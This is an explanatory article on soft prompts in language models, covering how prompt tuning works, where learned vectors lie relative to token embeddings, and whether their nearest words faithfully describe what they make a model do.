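# Interpreting soft prompts and learned embeddings in language models

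## What is a soft prompt, and how does it differ from a written one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. People usually direct a model with a written prompt, such as an instruction or a few examples, placed before the material they want it to work on. A soft prompt, also called a continuous prompt, serves the same purpose, but it is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text. A training procedure finds these vectors, and they enter the model where the numbers representing words would normally go. The model's own weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by its earlier training, don't change. A prompt made of ordinary text is called a hard prompt, even if a person can't make sense of the text.

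### From a sentence to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook chapter *Transformers*, the phrase "Thanks for all the" might become the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers are used only to look up rows in the embedding matrix, a table in the model with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of fixed length *d*, called the token's embedding.

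From here on, the model works only with vectors. The first layer takes in four vectors and outputs four of the same length, which go into the next layer. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so the vector that began as "the" gradually takes in information from the words before it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ideally, "fish" gets a high probability. Many models use the embedding matrix for this comparison too, so the same table converts words to vectors and vectors to scores over words.

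The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers, 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters. Its embedding matrix therefore holds about 579 million numbers.

### How prompt tuning works

Prompt tuning is possible because the model's layers do arithmetic on whatever vectors they receive, whether or not those vectors came from the embedding table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) named the method and gave it its simplest form in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They choose a length *L*, create *L* vectors of dimension *d*, and place them before the embeddings of the input. If the input has *n* tokens, the first layer receives *L* + *n* vectors.

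Training needs examples of the task, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*. Suppose *x* is a film review and *y* is the word "positive". The model processes the soft prompt and the review and gives "positive" a probability of, say, 0.2. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each number in the soft prompt would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This calculation runs back through every layer of the model, but the update changes only the *L* vectors. Lester and colleagues repeated this process 30,000 times, with 32 examples each time.

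As a formula, the procedure looks for

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times d}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta}\left(y_t\mid P,\,x,\,y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here *P* is the soft prompt, a grid of *L* rows and *d* columns. *D* is the set of task examples, θ is the model's frozen weights, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the correct answer, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. Details vary between papers. For example, *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum by the length of the answer.

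The search for the best hard prompt uses the same formula, with the extra condition that every row of *P* must be a row of the embedding matrix. This makes the problem much harder, because a search program can't move a little way from "summarize" towards "shorten" and has to swap whole tokens and test the results. Without the condition, the search can follow the gradient at every step.

The vectors need starting values. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary, and the embeddings of the task's own answer words, such as "positive" and "negative". The answer words worked best in small models, and at the largest size the choice made no difference. A real token whose embedding serves as the starting point is called the initialization token. It matters for interpretation because a learned vector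 near some word may have moved there in training or may have started there. Different random starts also give different soft prompts for the same task, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prompt Waywardness*, so there is no single "right" set of vectors to decode.

Soft prompts are small compared with the models they are used with. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts of 256 vectors for a model with *d* = 2,880, so each prompt has 256 × 2,880 = 737,280 trained numbers. That is about one for every 28,000 parameters in gpt-oss-20b, which has vectors of the same length and 20.9 billion parameters. Many tasks need even fewer vectors. Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 and saw only marginal gains beyond 20, and their largest model did well with a single vector.

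### Prefixes and new tokens

Prompt tuning has two close relatives, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

Prefix tuning is slightly older. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, also froze the model and put trained vectors before the input, but they trained a separate set of vectors for every layer. A prefix therefore acts on each layer directly, while an ordinary soft prompt influences the upper layers only through the lower ones. Li and Liang tested how much this helps by having GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, turn tables of restaurant data into sentences. On BLEU, which scores overlap with sentences written by people, the full prefix reached 69.7, ten vectors at the input alone reached 62.2, and one vector reached 48.1. They concluded that hard prompts are the least expressive, followed by input vectors and then prefixes. However, their version of GPT-2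 had only 345 million parameters, and the shortfall of input-only vectors tends to shrink in bigger models.

The extra power makes a prefix harder to interpret. The vectors it adds at layer 12 are among the model's intermediate results, and words do not enter the model there. Comparing these vectors with word embeddings is therefore much less justified than comparing the vectors of a soft prompt, which at least enter the model where words do.

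The other related method trains a single new token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one row to the embedding matrix and train only that row, so that asking for "a [new token] answer" produces answers of a chosen kind. Mathematically, this is close to a soft prompt with *L* = 1, but people use the new token as a word within a sentence, while a soft prompt usually stands as a separate block.

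### Why people use soft prompts

The usual way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, which continues training its weights on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. With soft prompts, all tasks share one copy of the model, and each task adds a small file. The model can also process requests for different tasks together, since they differ only in their input.

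In 2021, Lester and colleagues tested whether prompt tuning could compete with full fine-tuning. They used T5, a family of Google models in five sizes, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, soft prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters per task. Soft prompts also did far better than prompts written by hand. A mid-sized T5 with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, which was more than 220 times larger and was given written examples in its prompt.

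The result depended on an extra training step that people tend to forget. T5 had learned to fill marked gaps in text, and in that state it responded badly to soft prompts. Several of the mid-sized models often failed to produce a single permissible answer. Lester and colleagues first had to train the models further to continue text, which is how most current language models learn.

In some of their tests, soft prompts also did better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions from school textbooks, against 54.3 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on two other question sets. Lester and colleagues suggest that frozen weights leave less room for memorizing the quirks of one dataset. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

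Soft prompts are still in use. Zhang and colleagues use them to transfer what specialist versions of a model learned through reinforcement learning. With up to 32 simultaneous requests, each with its own soft prompt, their system generated text at a speed within 1.5% of the bare model's. With all 32 running, it was 2.4 times as fast as with LoRA, a common alternative that adds small trained matrices inside the model's layers.

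### Why they look readable

Most of what training does to a neural network is opaque, but soft prompts seem easier to interpret. Their vectors have the same dimension as word embeddings, enter the model at the same point, and do work that a written instruction could do. Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, since the *L* rows can be the embeddings of real tokens. For these reasons, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it "tempting" in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* to treat the vectors as a kind of text.

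Every token has an embedding, but not every point in the embedding space corresponds to a token. The embedding matrix of gpt-oss-20b contains 201,088 points in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and everything else in that space is unlabelled. For example, the layers can process the average of the rows for "film" and "book" like any other input, but no token has that embedding, and no rule of the model makes it mean "film or book". Prompt tuning can end at any such point.

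Nearest-token projection matches each learned vector to the token whose row in the embedding matrix is nearest. The result can depend on how "nearest" is measured. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 1) and (4, 0), and training has produced the vector (2, 1.5). The first token is closer by ordinary distance and by angle. The second scores higher by dot product, the measure Khashabi and colleagues use, at 8 to 3.5, because dot products favour long vectors.

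Patel and colleagues suggest two reasons why the projection might lose what matters, though they did not measure either. The first is that tokens are so sparse in the space that even the closest one is probably far from the vector being projected. The second is that the model received only exact token embeddings during its original training, so nothing forced its behaviour between them to be smooth or sensible. The second seems more serious, because if it is right, even a vector close to a word's embedding could have a quite different effect from that word.

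### What counts as a faithful reading

Any method for turning vectors into words will produce some words, so we need a way to tell a good reading from one that merely sounds good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made that prediction. They add that human opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell by looking would already understand the model. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on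 some input.

A faithful reading of a soft prompt reflects what the learned vectors make the model do. A soft prompt trained on film reviews might be read as "Decide whether the review is positive or negative". That reading is plausible, but anyone could have written it after a glance at the training data, without looking at the vectors.

The test that researchers have settled on is to try the reading out. Patel and colleagues define one version, the difference in task performance between the soft prompt and its nearest-token text. Hewitt and colleagues use the same idea for new words and call it plug-in evaluation: take out the learned vectors, put the reading in their place as plain text, and measure how much of the effect remains. If *S*₀ is the score with no prompt, *S*ₛₒ𝒻ₜ the score with the soft prompt and *S*ₜₑₓₜ the score with the reading, the share that survives is

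$$\frac{S_{\text{text}}-S_0}{S_{\text{soft}}-S_0}$$

On a task with two possible answers, a model might get 50% right unaided, 90% with the soft prompt and 70% with the reading. The reading has then kept half of the soft prompt's effect, but without subtracting *S*₀ it would appear to have kept 78%. Published figures are not all calculated the same way. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that machine-written descriptions keep 32% of a soft prompt's performance on average, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the 32% is a share of.

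Plug-in evaluation is much better than judging by eye, but it can mislead in both directions. A high score shows that the text and the vectors have similar effects on the examples tested. Concluding that they work in the same way requires assuming that models making the same predictions must reason alike, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many tests of faithfulness. But two quite different prompts could both push a model towards the answers "positive" and "negative".

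A low score is also ambiguous, because the reading might be correct but the model unable to follow it. In Li and Liang's early trials, GPT-2 and BART failed when given written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence", which a person could follow. Both models did the tasks when given trained vectors instead.

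## Where do learned vectors lie among the embeddings of real words?

Interpreting a soft prompt by its nearest tokens assumes that the learned vectors lie near the embeddings of real words. In the workshop paper *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They concluded that comparing the two directly may mislead. They also warned that prompts nobody can read might leave deployed models open to malicious manipulation. Kongsomjit and colleagues (2026) cite the paper to support the view that nearest tokens are a poor guide to interpreting soft prompts.

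"Distinct regions" can mean that a learned vector points in a direction that no word's embedding does, or that it is much longer or shorter than any word's embedding. These differences have separate consequences.

### Direction, length and distance

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.6 is a strong resemblance. Straight-line distance mixes direction with length:

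$$\lVert a-b\rVert^{2}=\lVert a\rVert^{2}+\lVert b\rVert^{2}-2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos(a,b)$$

Suppose a word's embedding has length 1. Another vector of length 1 is 0.89 away if the cosine between them is 0.6, and 1.33 away if it is 0.12. Stretching the vector with cosine 0.12 to length 12.8 puts it 12.7 away without changing its direction. We therefore can't tell from a large distance alone whether two vectors differ in direction or in length.

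### Vectors made from speech

The most detailed measurements come from a speech experiment in *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026). The team connected a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model through an adapter, a single trained matrix with a normalization step on either side. The encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors, one for each short frame of audio. The adapter turns each of these into one input vector for the language model, which transcribes the speech.

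The adapter computes new vectors for every utterance, so they are not task prompts. But like soft prompts, they come from gradient descent through a frozen model, and nothing required them to resemble words.

The adapters work well. With the encoder of Whisper-Small, a speech recognizer from OpenAI, and Google's text-only model Gemma-2-2B, the word error rate on clearly read English was 3.24%. The test recordings produced vectors that Gemma had never received, and it still transcribed them, so its behaviour must be fairly orderly in at least this part of the space. This partly answers the worry of Patel and colleagues that a model might behave erratically away from the exact embeddings it saw in training.

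Kielian and colleagues took speech vectors from 200 recordings and found the token embedding with the highest cosine similarity to each. The median similarity was between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the adapter and the language model, which is only a little higher than a random direction would get. The same search for the embeddings of 10,000 real tokens, excluding each token's match with itself, gave medians between 0.55 and 0.63. A typical speech vector, unlike a typical token embedding, therefore has no token embedding pointing in roughly the same direction.

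Length is less consistent across models. In the two Gemma models, the speech vectors were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token embedding, so length alone would not clearly set them apart from words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, they were about 12.8 times as long. All of these adapters initially produced vectors of average token length, so the increase came from training. Fixing the length of the Qwen2.5 vectors at one, almost exactly the length of its token embeddings, raised the error rate from 4.33% to 5.61%. However, that version also fixed the length of the adapter's inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of output length.

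The team also pooled 163,983 token embeddings from Gemma-2-2B with 12,000 speech vectors and found each one's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. No token had a speech vector among its ten, and only two speech vectors had a token among theirs. Many speech vectors had closely related vectors in the pool, such as the same frame passed through a second adapter, which made a clean split somewhat more likely. But the highest cosine similarity between any speech vector and any token was 0.189, which doesn't depend on what else was in the pool.

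The speech vectors also differ from token embeddings in how their length is distributed across directions. Kielian and colleagues ranked the 2,304 directions of Gemma-2's embedding space by how strongly token embeddings extend along them. The top 64 directions accounted for 27.9% of the squared length of tokens left out of the ranking, but only 5.4% to 7.2% of the squared length of the speech vectors. If length were spread evenly over all directions, the share would be 2.8%. Most of the features that distinguish one word from another are only weakly present in the speech vectors.

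It is unclear how much of this applies to task prompts. One adapter's vectors can span at most 417 or 769 dimensions, depending on the encoder, while a task prompt can vary in every dimension of the embedding space. The figures for task prompts also vary. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports cosines of about 0.09 between a prompt trained to make answers concise and its nearest tokens, which puts the prompt as far from real tokens as the speech vectors are. Zhang and colleagues started their prompts from real tokens, and in five of six models the trained vectors had a median cosine of 0.25 to 0.34 with the token they started from. Those vectors moved far from their starting tokens but remained noticeably closer to a word than the speech vectors are.

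### The effect of the starting point

A learned vector's starting point may affect its final position more than the task does. Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, tested this with LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They trained prompts of 20 vectors, mainly on questions about Wikipedia passages, and some on arithmetic. They set out to learn whether a different starting point would prevent "embedding collapse", a reported tendency of learned vectors to settle among the existing token embeddings.

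The starting vectors came from several distributions. One was a narrow bell curve around zero. Another had the same average and pattern of variation as the model's own embeddings. For a third, the program drew samples from a wider bell curve and tended to discard those that landed where tokens are dense.

The vectors often stayed roughly where they had begun. Those that started in a tight patch remained in it, while those that started in a broad cloud kept some of its shape after training, with many of them far from the tokens in the training text. The size of the training steps also affected the result. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, and a soft prompt's position depends partly on its initialization.

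Sedov and colleagues report that the unusual locations didn't reduce the final quality, which was the same for every start, although prompts that began far away took longer to reach it. They found the same when they added trained vectors to the last three layers. They tested only one small model, and the result may depend on which model they chose, since Lester and colleagues had found that the starting values did affect accuracy in the smaller T5 models.

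The evidence on position is also mostly visual, consisting largely of plots that flatten the embedding space to two dimensions, usually the two directions of greatest variation. In Gemma-2, Kielian and colleagues found that these two directions account for only 5.0% of the variation among tokens. This kind of flattening can only shrink distances, so groups that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full space. The finding that many learned vectors stayed away from the tokens is therefore fairly safe. But vectors that look close together may be separated in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

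A few trained vectors seemed to land among the token embeddings, so those few might account for all of the prompt's effect. Sedov and colleagues argue that the distant vectors must also have contributed, because very short prompts are known to perform poorly. This argument is reasonable but indirect. They could have tested it directly by deleting the distant vectors and measuring the accuracy again.

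### Is there a vocabulary manifold?

The embeddings of real words don't determine a single smooth surface, so the common description of vectors like these as lying "off the vocabulary manifold" is not well defined. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension if you zoom in far enough, as the Earth's surface looks like a plane from where we stand. The vocabulary is a finite set of points, so if you zoom in far enough on any token, you see no others. Infinitely many smooth surfaces pass through these points, and many of them also pass through any given soft prompt.

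The phrase is more informative than "this vector isn't a token" only if it means that token embeddings are scattered as if sampled from a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the soft prompt lies away from that surface.

The claim about tokens can be tested by counting each token's neighbors. On a surface with *d* dimensions, the number of tokens within a distance *r* of a given token grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*. Doubling the distance gives four times as many tokens if *d* is 2, and 1,024 times as many if *d* is 10. The dimension is the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. If the slope around a token changes significantly as the distance grows, the test rejects a smooth manifold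 there.

They ran the test on GPT-2 and three models of about 7 billion parameters. Between 33 and 68 tokens per model failed, out of vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000. These failures are probably not all due to chance. Their rate, about one in a thousand, matches the significance threshold, but the reported p-values already allow for the number of tests, and the smallest one for each model was below one in a million.

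Robinson and colleagues also tested a more permissive structure called a fiber bundle, which can have more dimensions close up than at a distance, much as a rope looks like a line until you are near enough to see its thickness. Far fewer tokens were incompatible with this structure: at most 19 in GPT-2, three or fewer in two other models, and none in Pythia-6.9B.

A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one genuine failure of the test rules it out, but passing the test is uninformative. A failure can also mean that the surface bends very sharply near the token instead of breaking. Robinson and colleagues also argued more broadly that the dimension varies greatly from token to token. At short distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 20 or less and another quarter had 531 or more.

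Most of that variation is an artefact. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) traces it to a small group of unusually short embeddings near the origin. Two ordinary embeddings of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart, but a very short one is only about 1 away from either. A few hundred short embeddings therefore become the nearest neighbours of almost every other embedding, all at nearly the same distance. The number of neighbours then rises sharply over a tiny increase in distance, which makes a dimension estimate based on nearest neighbours very high.

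Quemy reran the test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 tokens of GPT-2. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings cut the median dimension from 507 to 41. The number of tokens rejected outright hardly changed, from three to two, so the short embeddings don't explain the rejections.

The correction also overturned a finding in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa et al., 2025) that the intrinsic dimension of a model's token embeddings grows with model size. Across Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, the estimate had risen from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. With the short embeddings removed, it stayed between about 10 and 17.

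Quemy's corrected estimates of the dimension were between about 10 and 20 for twelve of the thirteen models. The true values may be higher, since the method estimated 28 dimensions for artificial data that had 40. Estimates from different regions of the same vocabulary agreed to within about 10%, which is much closer to what a single surface would give. However, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the dimension around a given token often correlates between models of the same family. This suggests that the differences in dimension between tokens aren't just noise, although related models could share an artefact as easily as a real structure.

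The vocabulary does seem to have a low-dimensional structure, with a handful of tokens where a smooth surface fails, but this doesn't establish that soft prompts lie off that surface. Testing that would require fitting a surface to the tokens and measuring how far the soft prompts are from it. Kielian and colleagues instead measured closeness to individual tokens, and a point can be close to a token without lying on the surface. For example, pairs of token embeddings in Gemma-2 have an average cosine of 0.13. If two embeddings with that cosine are equally long, the point halfway between them has a cosine of 0.75 with each. That is closer than most tokens are to their own nearest neighbours, yet the halfway point may not lie on the surface. The speech vectors are far from every token, but it is only a guess that they lie off the surface.

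If a soft prompt vector has ordinary length and points away from all the words, its nearest token by straight-line distance will tend to be one with a short embedding, for the same reason that short embeddings are often close to real tokens. In some models, these include padding entries that no text uses. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

### From position to meaning

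Nearest-token projection assumes that vectors with the same neighbours affect the model similarly. A result from Kielian and colleagues counts against this even for ordinary words. They replaced most of the token embeddings in Gemma-3-4B with embeddings converted from Gemma-2-2B, using two linear maps. One map could stretch and shrink directions to get the best fit, and the other could essentially only rotate. On tokens that neither map was fitted to, the two maps positioned the embeddings almost equally well, with the nearest original embedding being that of the correct token 98.6% of the time for the first map and 97.5% for the second.

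They then gave the altered models a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. The unaltered model got 78.6% right, the model with the first map got 77.2%, and the model with the second got 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In transplants from other model families, shrinking the converted embeddings to a length of one reduced accuracy to chance, even though their directions stayed the same.

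Vectors in quite different places can also carry the same content. Kielian and colleagues trained adapters for a second speech encoder, Moonshine-Base, and its vectors formed a separate group, away from both the tokens and the Whisper vectors. Moonshine vectors made up at most 0.37% of the Whisper vectors' ten nearest neighbours, so there is no single "soft prompt region" here. Yet Gemma-2 transcribed the same recordings from either kind, with word error rates of 3.24% and 4.49%.

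This supports the caution of Bailey and colleagues about comparing soft prompts with words. If a vector has no word near it, the nearest word is an unreliable guide to its meaning. A remote vector can still have a meaning that words could express, though. The speech vectors are about as far from any token as a random direction is, yet each series of them has an accurate description in plain English, which is the sentence the person spoke.

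## What do the nearest words of a soft prompt tell us?

Nearest-token projection takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the task, but Kongsomjit and colleagues describe the results of earlier attempts as often misleading or completely uninformative. Some findings are more encouraging. To judge them, we need to know which neighbours a vector would have by chance, and which it would have only because its training started near them.

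### How the projection works

Patel and colleagues write the projection as

$$f(p)=\arg\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}} D(e_v,\,p)$$

Here *p* is a learned vector, 𝒱 is the vocabulary, *e*ᵥ is the embedding of token *v*, and *D* is a measure of distance. For each *p*, a program calculates the distance to every row of the embedding matrix and returns the token with the smallest distance. A prompt of 256 vectors requires about 51 million comparisons with the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss-20b, which is little work for a modern computer. Researchers often list the five nearest tokens instead of one, to see whether they have anything in common.

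The program projects each vector separately, but attention in the model lets the vectors of a prompt influence one another. The projection therefore can't capture any meaning that depends on a combination of vectors.

The choice of *D* also matters. The dot product grows with vector length, so it can fail to match even a real word's embedding to that word. Suppose one token has the embedding (1, 0) and another has (3, 0). The dot product of (1, 0) with itself is 1, but with (3, 0) it is 3, so the first token projects to the second. A prompt made entirely of ordinary words could therefore project to a different text. Straight-line distance matches the first token correctly, because it is 0 away from itself and 2 away from the other. Cosine similarity gives a tie, but only because the two embeddings point in the same direction.

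If all the vectors have length one, the token with the highest cosine similarity to the learned vector is also the closest in straight-line distance, because, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out, the distance between two such vectors is √(2 − 2cos). The two measures also agree on the nearest token if only the token embeddings share a length, because the length of the learned vector is the same in every comparison. In real models token embeddings differ in length, so a list of nearest words is hard to interpret unless we know which measure produced it.

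### Signs that the neighbours mean something

The best evidence for the method comes from Lester and colleagues, who looked up the nearest tokens to their T5 prompt vectors by cosine similarity. The five nearest tokens to a single vector were usually close in meaning. One vector's were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The nearest tokens to random vectors from the embedding space did not form such clusters. Lester and colleagues concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

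Lester and colleagues also found the task's answer words among the neighbours. When a vector had started as the embedding of an answer word, that word was often still nearby after training. Answer words also appeared near the vectors of prompts that had started from random numbers or random common words, and the same answer word tended to appear near several vectors. The researchers suggest that the prompt stores the permitted answers for the model to refer to.

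Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest words. About 20% of the questions belong to a category called "Nature/Science", so the prompt might be preparing the model for a scientific subject, although Lester and colleagues say this needs more investigation.

None of their prompts formed a readable sequence. In prompts of about 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest words. They attributed this either to spare capacity or to the model's difficulty in tying information to one position.

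*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) found a similar mixture with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. The nearest words by straight-line distance included "fluffy" and "paw" for a prompt used to recognize pet breeds, and "enjoyed" for one used to recognize food. The pet prompt's list also included "judge" and "cart", and its 16 words made no sense together. The paper draws no firm conclusion from these lists, because a vector may not mean the same thing as its nearest word.

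### Signs that they don't

Patel and colleagues are much more negative. They call the projected words "inscrutable gibberish" and say that replacing the soft prompt with those words loses all of its performance gain. They make both points in their introduction, as general observations about soft prompts.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a project page from April 2026, describes a soft prompt of four vectors that makes Google's Gemma 3 4B answer as if it had been told "Be concise". The soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions with that instruction. But its nearest words were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word meaning "became", all with cosine similarities of about 0.09.

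To judge a cosine of 0.09, we need to know how well the best match would do by chance. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the angles between random directions, which cluster around 90 degrees when there are many dimensions, approach a bell curve. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. But nearest-token projection reports only the highest of many cosines. With *N* tokens, the highest is roughly

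$$\cos_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

Suppose 128,000 token embeddings point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The natural logarithm of 128,000 is about 11.76, so the best match by chance has a cosine of about √(2 × 11.76 / 4,096), or 0.076.

Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 tokens and vectors of 2,560 numbers, for which the formula gives 0.099. This is slightly too high at these sizes, and a closer estimate is 0.09. "London" is therefore about as close to the trained vector as the closest of 262,000 tokens would be to a randomly picked direction. Real embeddings do not point in random directions, but this doesn't make the match more meaningful, because the formula gives an upper limit on the average best cosine for a randomly picked direction, however the embeddings are arranged.

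So for this prompt the projection returned nothing beyond chance, even though the prompt worked almost perfectly and "Be concise" would have described it.

### A word that stays nearest throughout training

In other prompts the nearest word is far closer than chance, but only because the vector was initialized from that word. Zhang and colleagues trained vectors for six models, including versions of GPT-OSS, MiMo and Nemotron. In five of the six, the vectors moved far from their initialization tokens, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34. Yet in all six, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their initialization token as the nearest word.

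These figures are consistent, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the initialization token's embedding has length 1 and training adds a change of length 3 at right angles to it. The new vector has length √(1 + 9), or about 3.16, and its cosine with the initialization token is 1/3.16, or about 0.32. Nine tenths of the vector's squared length now comes from training. But the best match by chance among 128,000 tokens has a cosine of only 0.076, so the initialization token is still the nearest word by a wide margin.

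For a change *k* times as long as the original embedding, the cosine is

$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^{2}}}$$

If the changes were at right angles, the medians that Zhang and colleagues report would correspond to *k* between about 2.8 and 3.9. The initialization token would fall to chance level only when *k* reached about 13.

Training does not move vectors at random, so it could push one towards a word that fits the task. But the push would have to be quite direct to make that word the nearest. If the change is three times as long as the original embedding, a word unrelated to the initialization token becomes the nearest only if its cosine with the change is above one third. A change that leans slightly towards fifty relevant words could alter the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the nearest word.

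The changes were also more structured than noise. Zhang and colleagues calculated an "effective rank" for each prompt, which estimates how many independent directions the changes to its 256 vectors use. It was between 44 and 157, lower than for shuffled or random changes. Training had therefore moved the vectors in a coordinated way that was not visible from their nearest words. Subtracting each vector's original embedding would isolate the change, but this requires a record of where each vector started.

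*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* reports the same persistence in a very different model. When the four vectors of a CLIP prompt started as the words "a photo of a", their nearest words after training were mostly still those words, so the readable phrase reflected what the researchers had typed in. Starting from those words gave no advantage in performance, since four vectors that started from random numbers reached the same average accuracy over 11 datasets, 72.65%.

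A single new token can behave in the same way. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a token to each of three large models and trained it to stand for reckless advice about extreme sports. They initialized it as a copy of the unrelated word "thing". After training, the models could detect almost perfectly whether an answer had the quality the token stood for, but the token's nearest word was still "thing" in all three. The cosine between the two was about 0.77 in OLMo, while in Qwen and Gemma the token had moved far away.

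### Which of the early findings hold up?

A soft prompt's starting point can explain several of the patterns that Lester and colleagues saw, most obviously why answer words persisted in prompts that had started from them.

Initialization can also explain the tight clusters. In their standard setup, the first few of the 100 vectors started as the answer words, and the rest started as tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common. Suppose one of these vectors started as "technology", which has a cosine of 0.6 with "Technologies". After the change in the illustration above, the vector would have a cosine of 0.32 with "technology" and about 0.19 with "Technologies". Both are well above 0.076, so the whole family of words would still be close to the vector, even if training had given it an unrelated function. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because those vectors had not started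 as words. A better comparison would have been with the same vectors before training.

The risk of a false discovery was especially high for two of the tasks Lester and colleagues used. The answers in these tasks are free text, so they had no fixed answer words to start the prompt from. They instead used words related to the task, such as "reading", "comprehension" and "reasoning" for one and "pronoun" and "resolution" for the other. Anyone who later found "reading" and "comprehension" among the nearest words might think training had produced a description of the task, when the researchers had put those words there at the start.

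The science words in the BoolQ prompts are harder to judge. If 98 vectors start from 5,000 common tokens, any particular token has about a 2% chance of being among them. If 20 of those tokens concerned science or technology, a prompt would start with 0.4 of them on average. So the starting words alone probably can't explain a high frequency of such words across independent runs. But runs that share a random seed would also share their starting words. Lester and colleagues also don't give comparable counts for other tasks. If prompts for a task about pronouns had just as many science words, those words would no longer be linked to BoolQ's content.

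The starting point also doesn't fully explain the repeated neighbours in long prompts. Even if the program could draw the same token twice, 98 draws from 5,000 tokens would produce only about one matching pair. The coordinated changes that Zhang and colleagues measured could be a cause, since a shift shared by many vectors would bring them closer to the same words. Nobody has tested this on the T5 prompts.

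The strongest evidence that the nearest words can reflect training comes from randomly initialized prompts, where answer words appeared even though the vectors had no initialization token to stay close to. T5 has about 32,000 tokens, and listing the five nearest words for each of a prompt's 100 vectors gives 500 entries. If every token were equally likely to fill each entry, a given answer word would have about a 1.6% chance of appearing anywhere in the lists. The true figure could be higher, because some tokens are probably close to everything, but chance is still unlikely to explain the same answer word appearing beside several vectors.

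"Fluffy" and "paw" seem to be the same kind of evidence, because the 16-vector CLIP prompts also started from random numbers. They are weaker examples, though, because someone picked them after seeing the list, whereas a task's answer words are known in advance.

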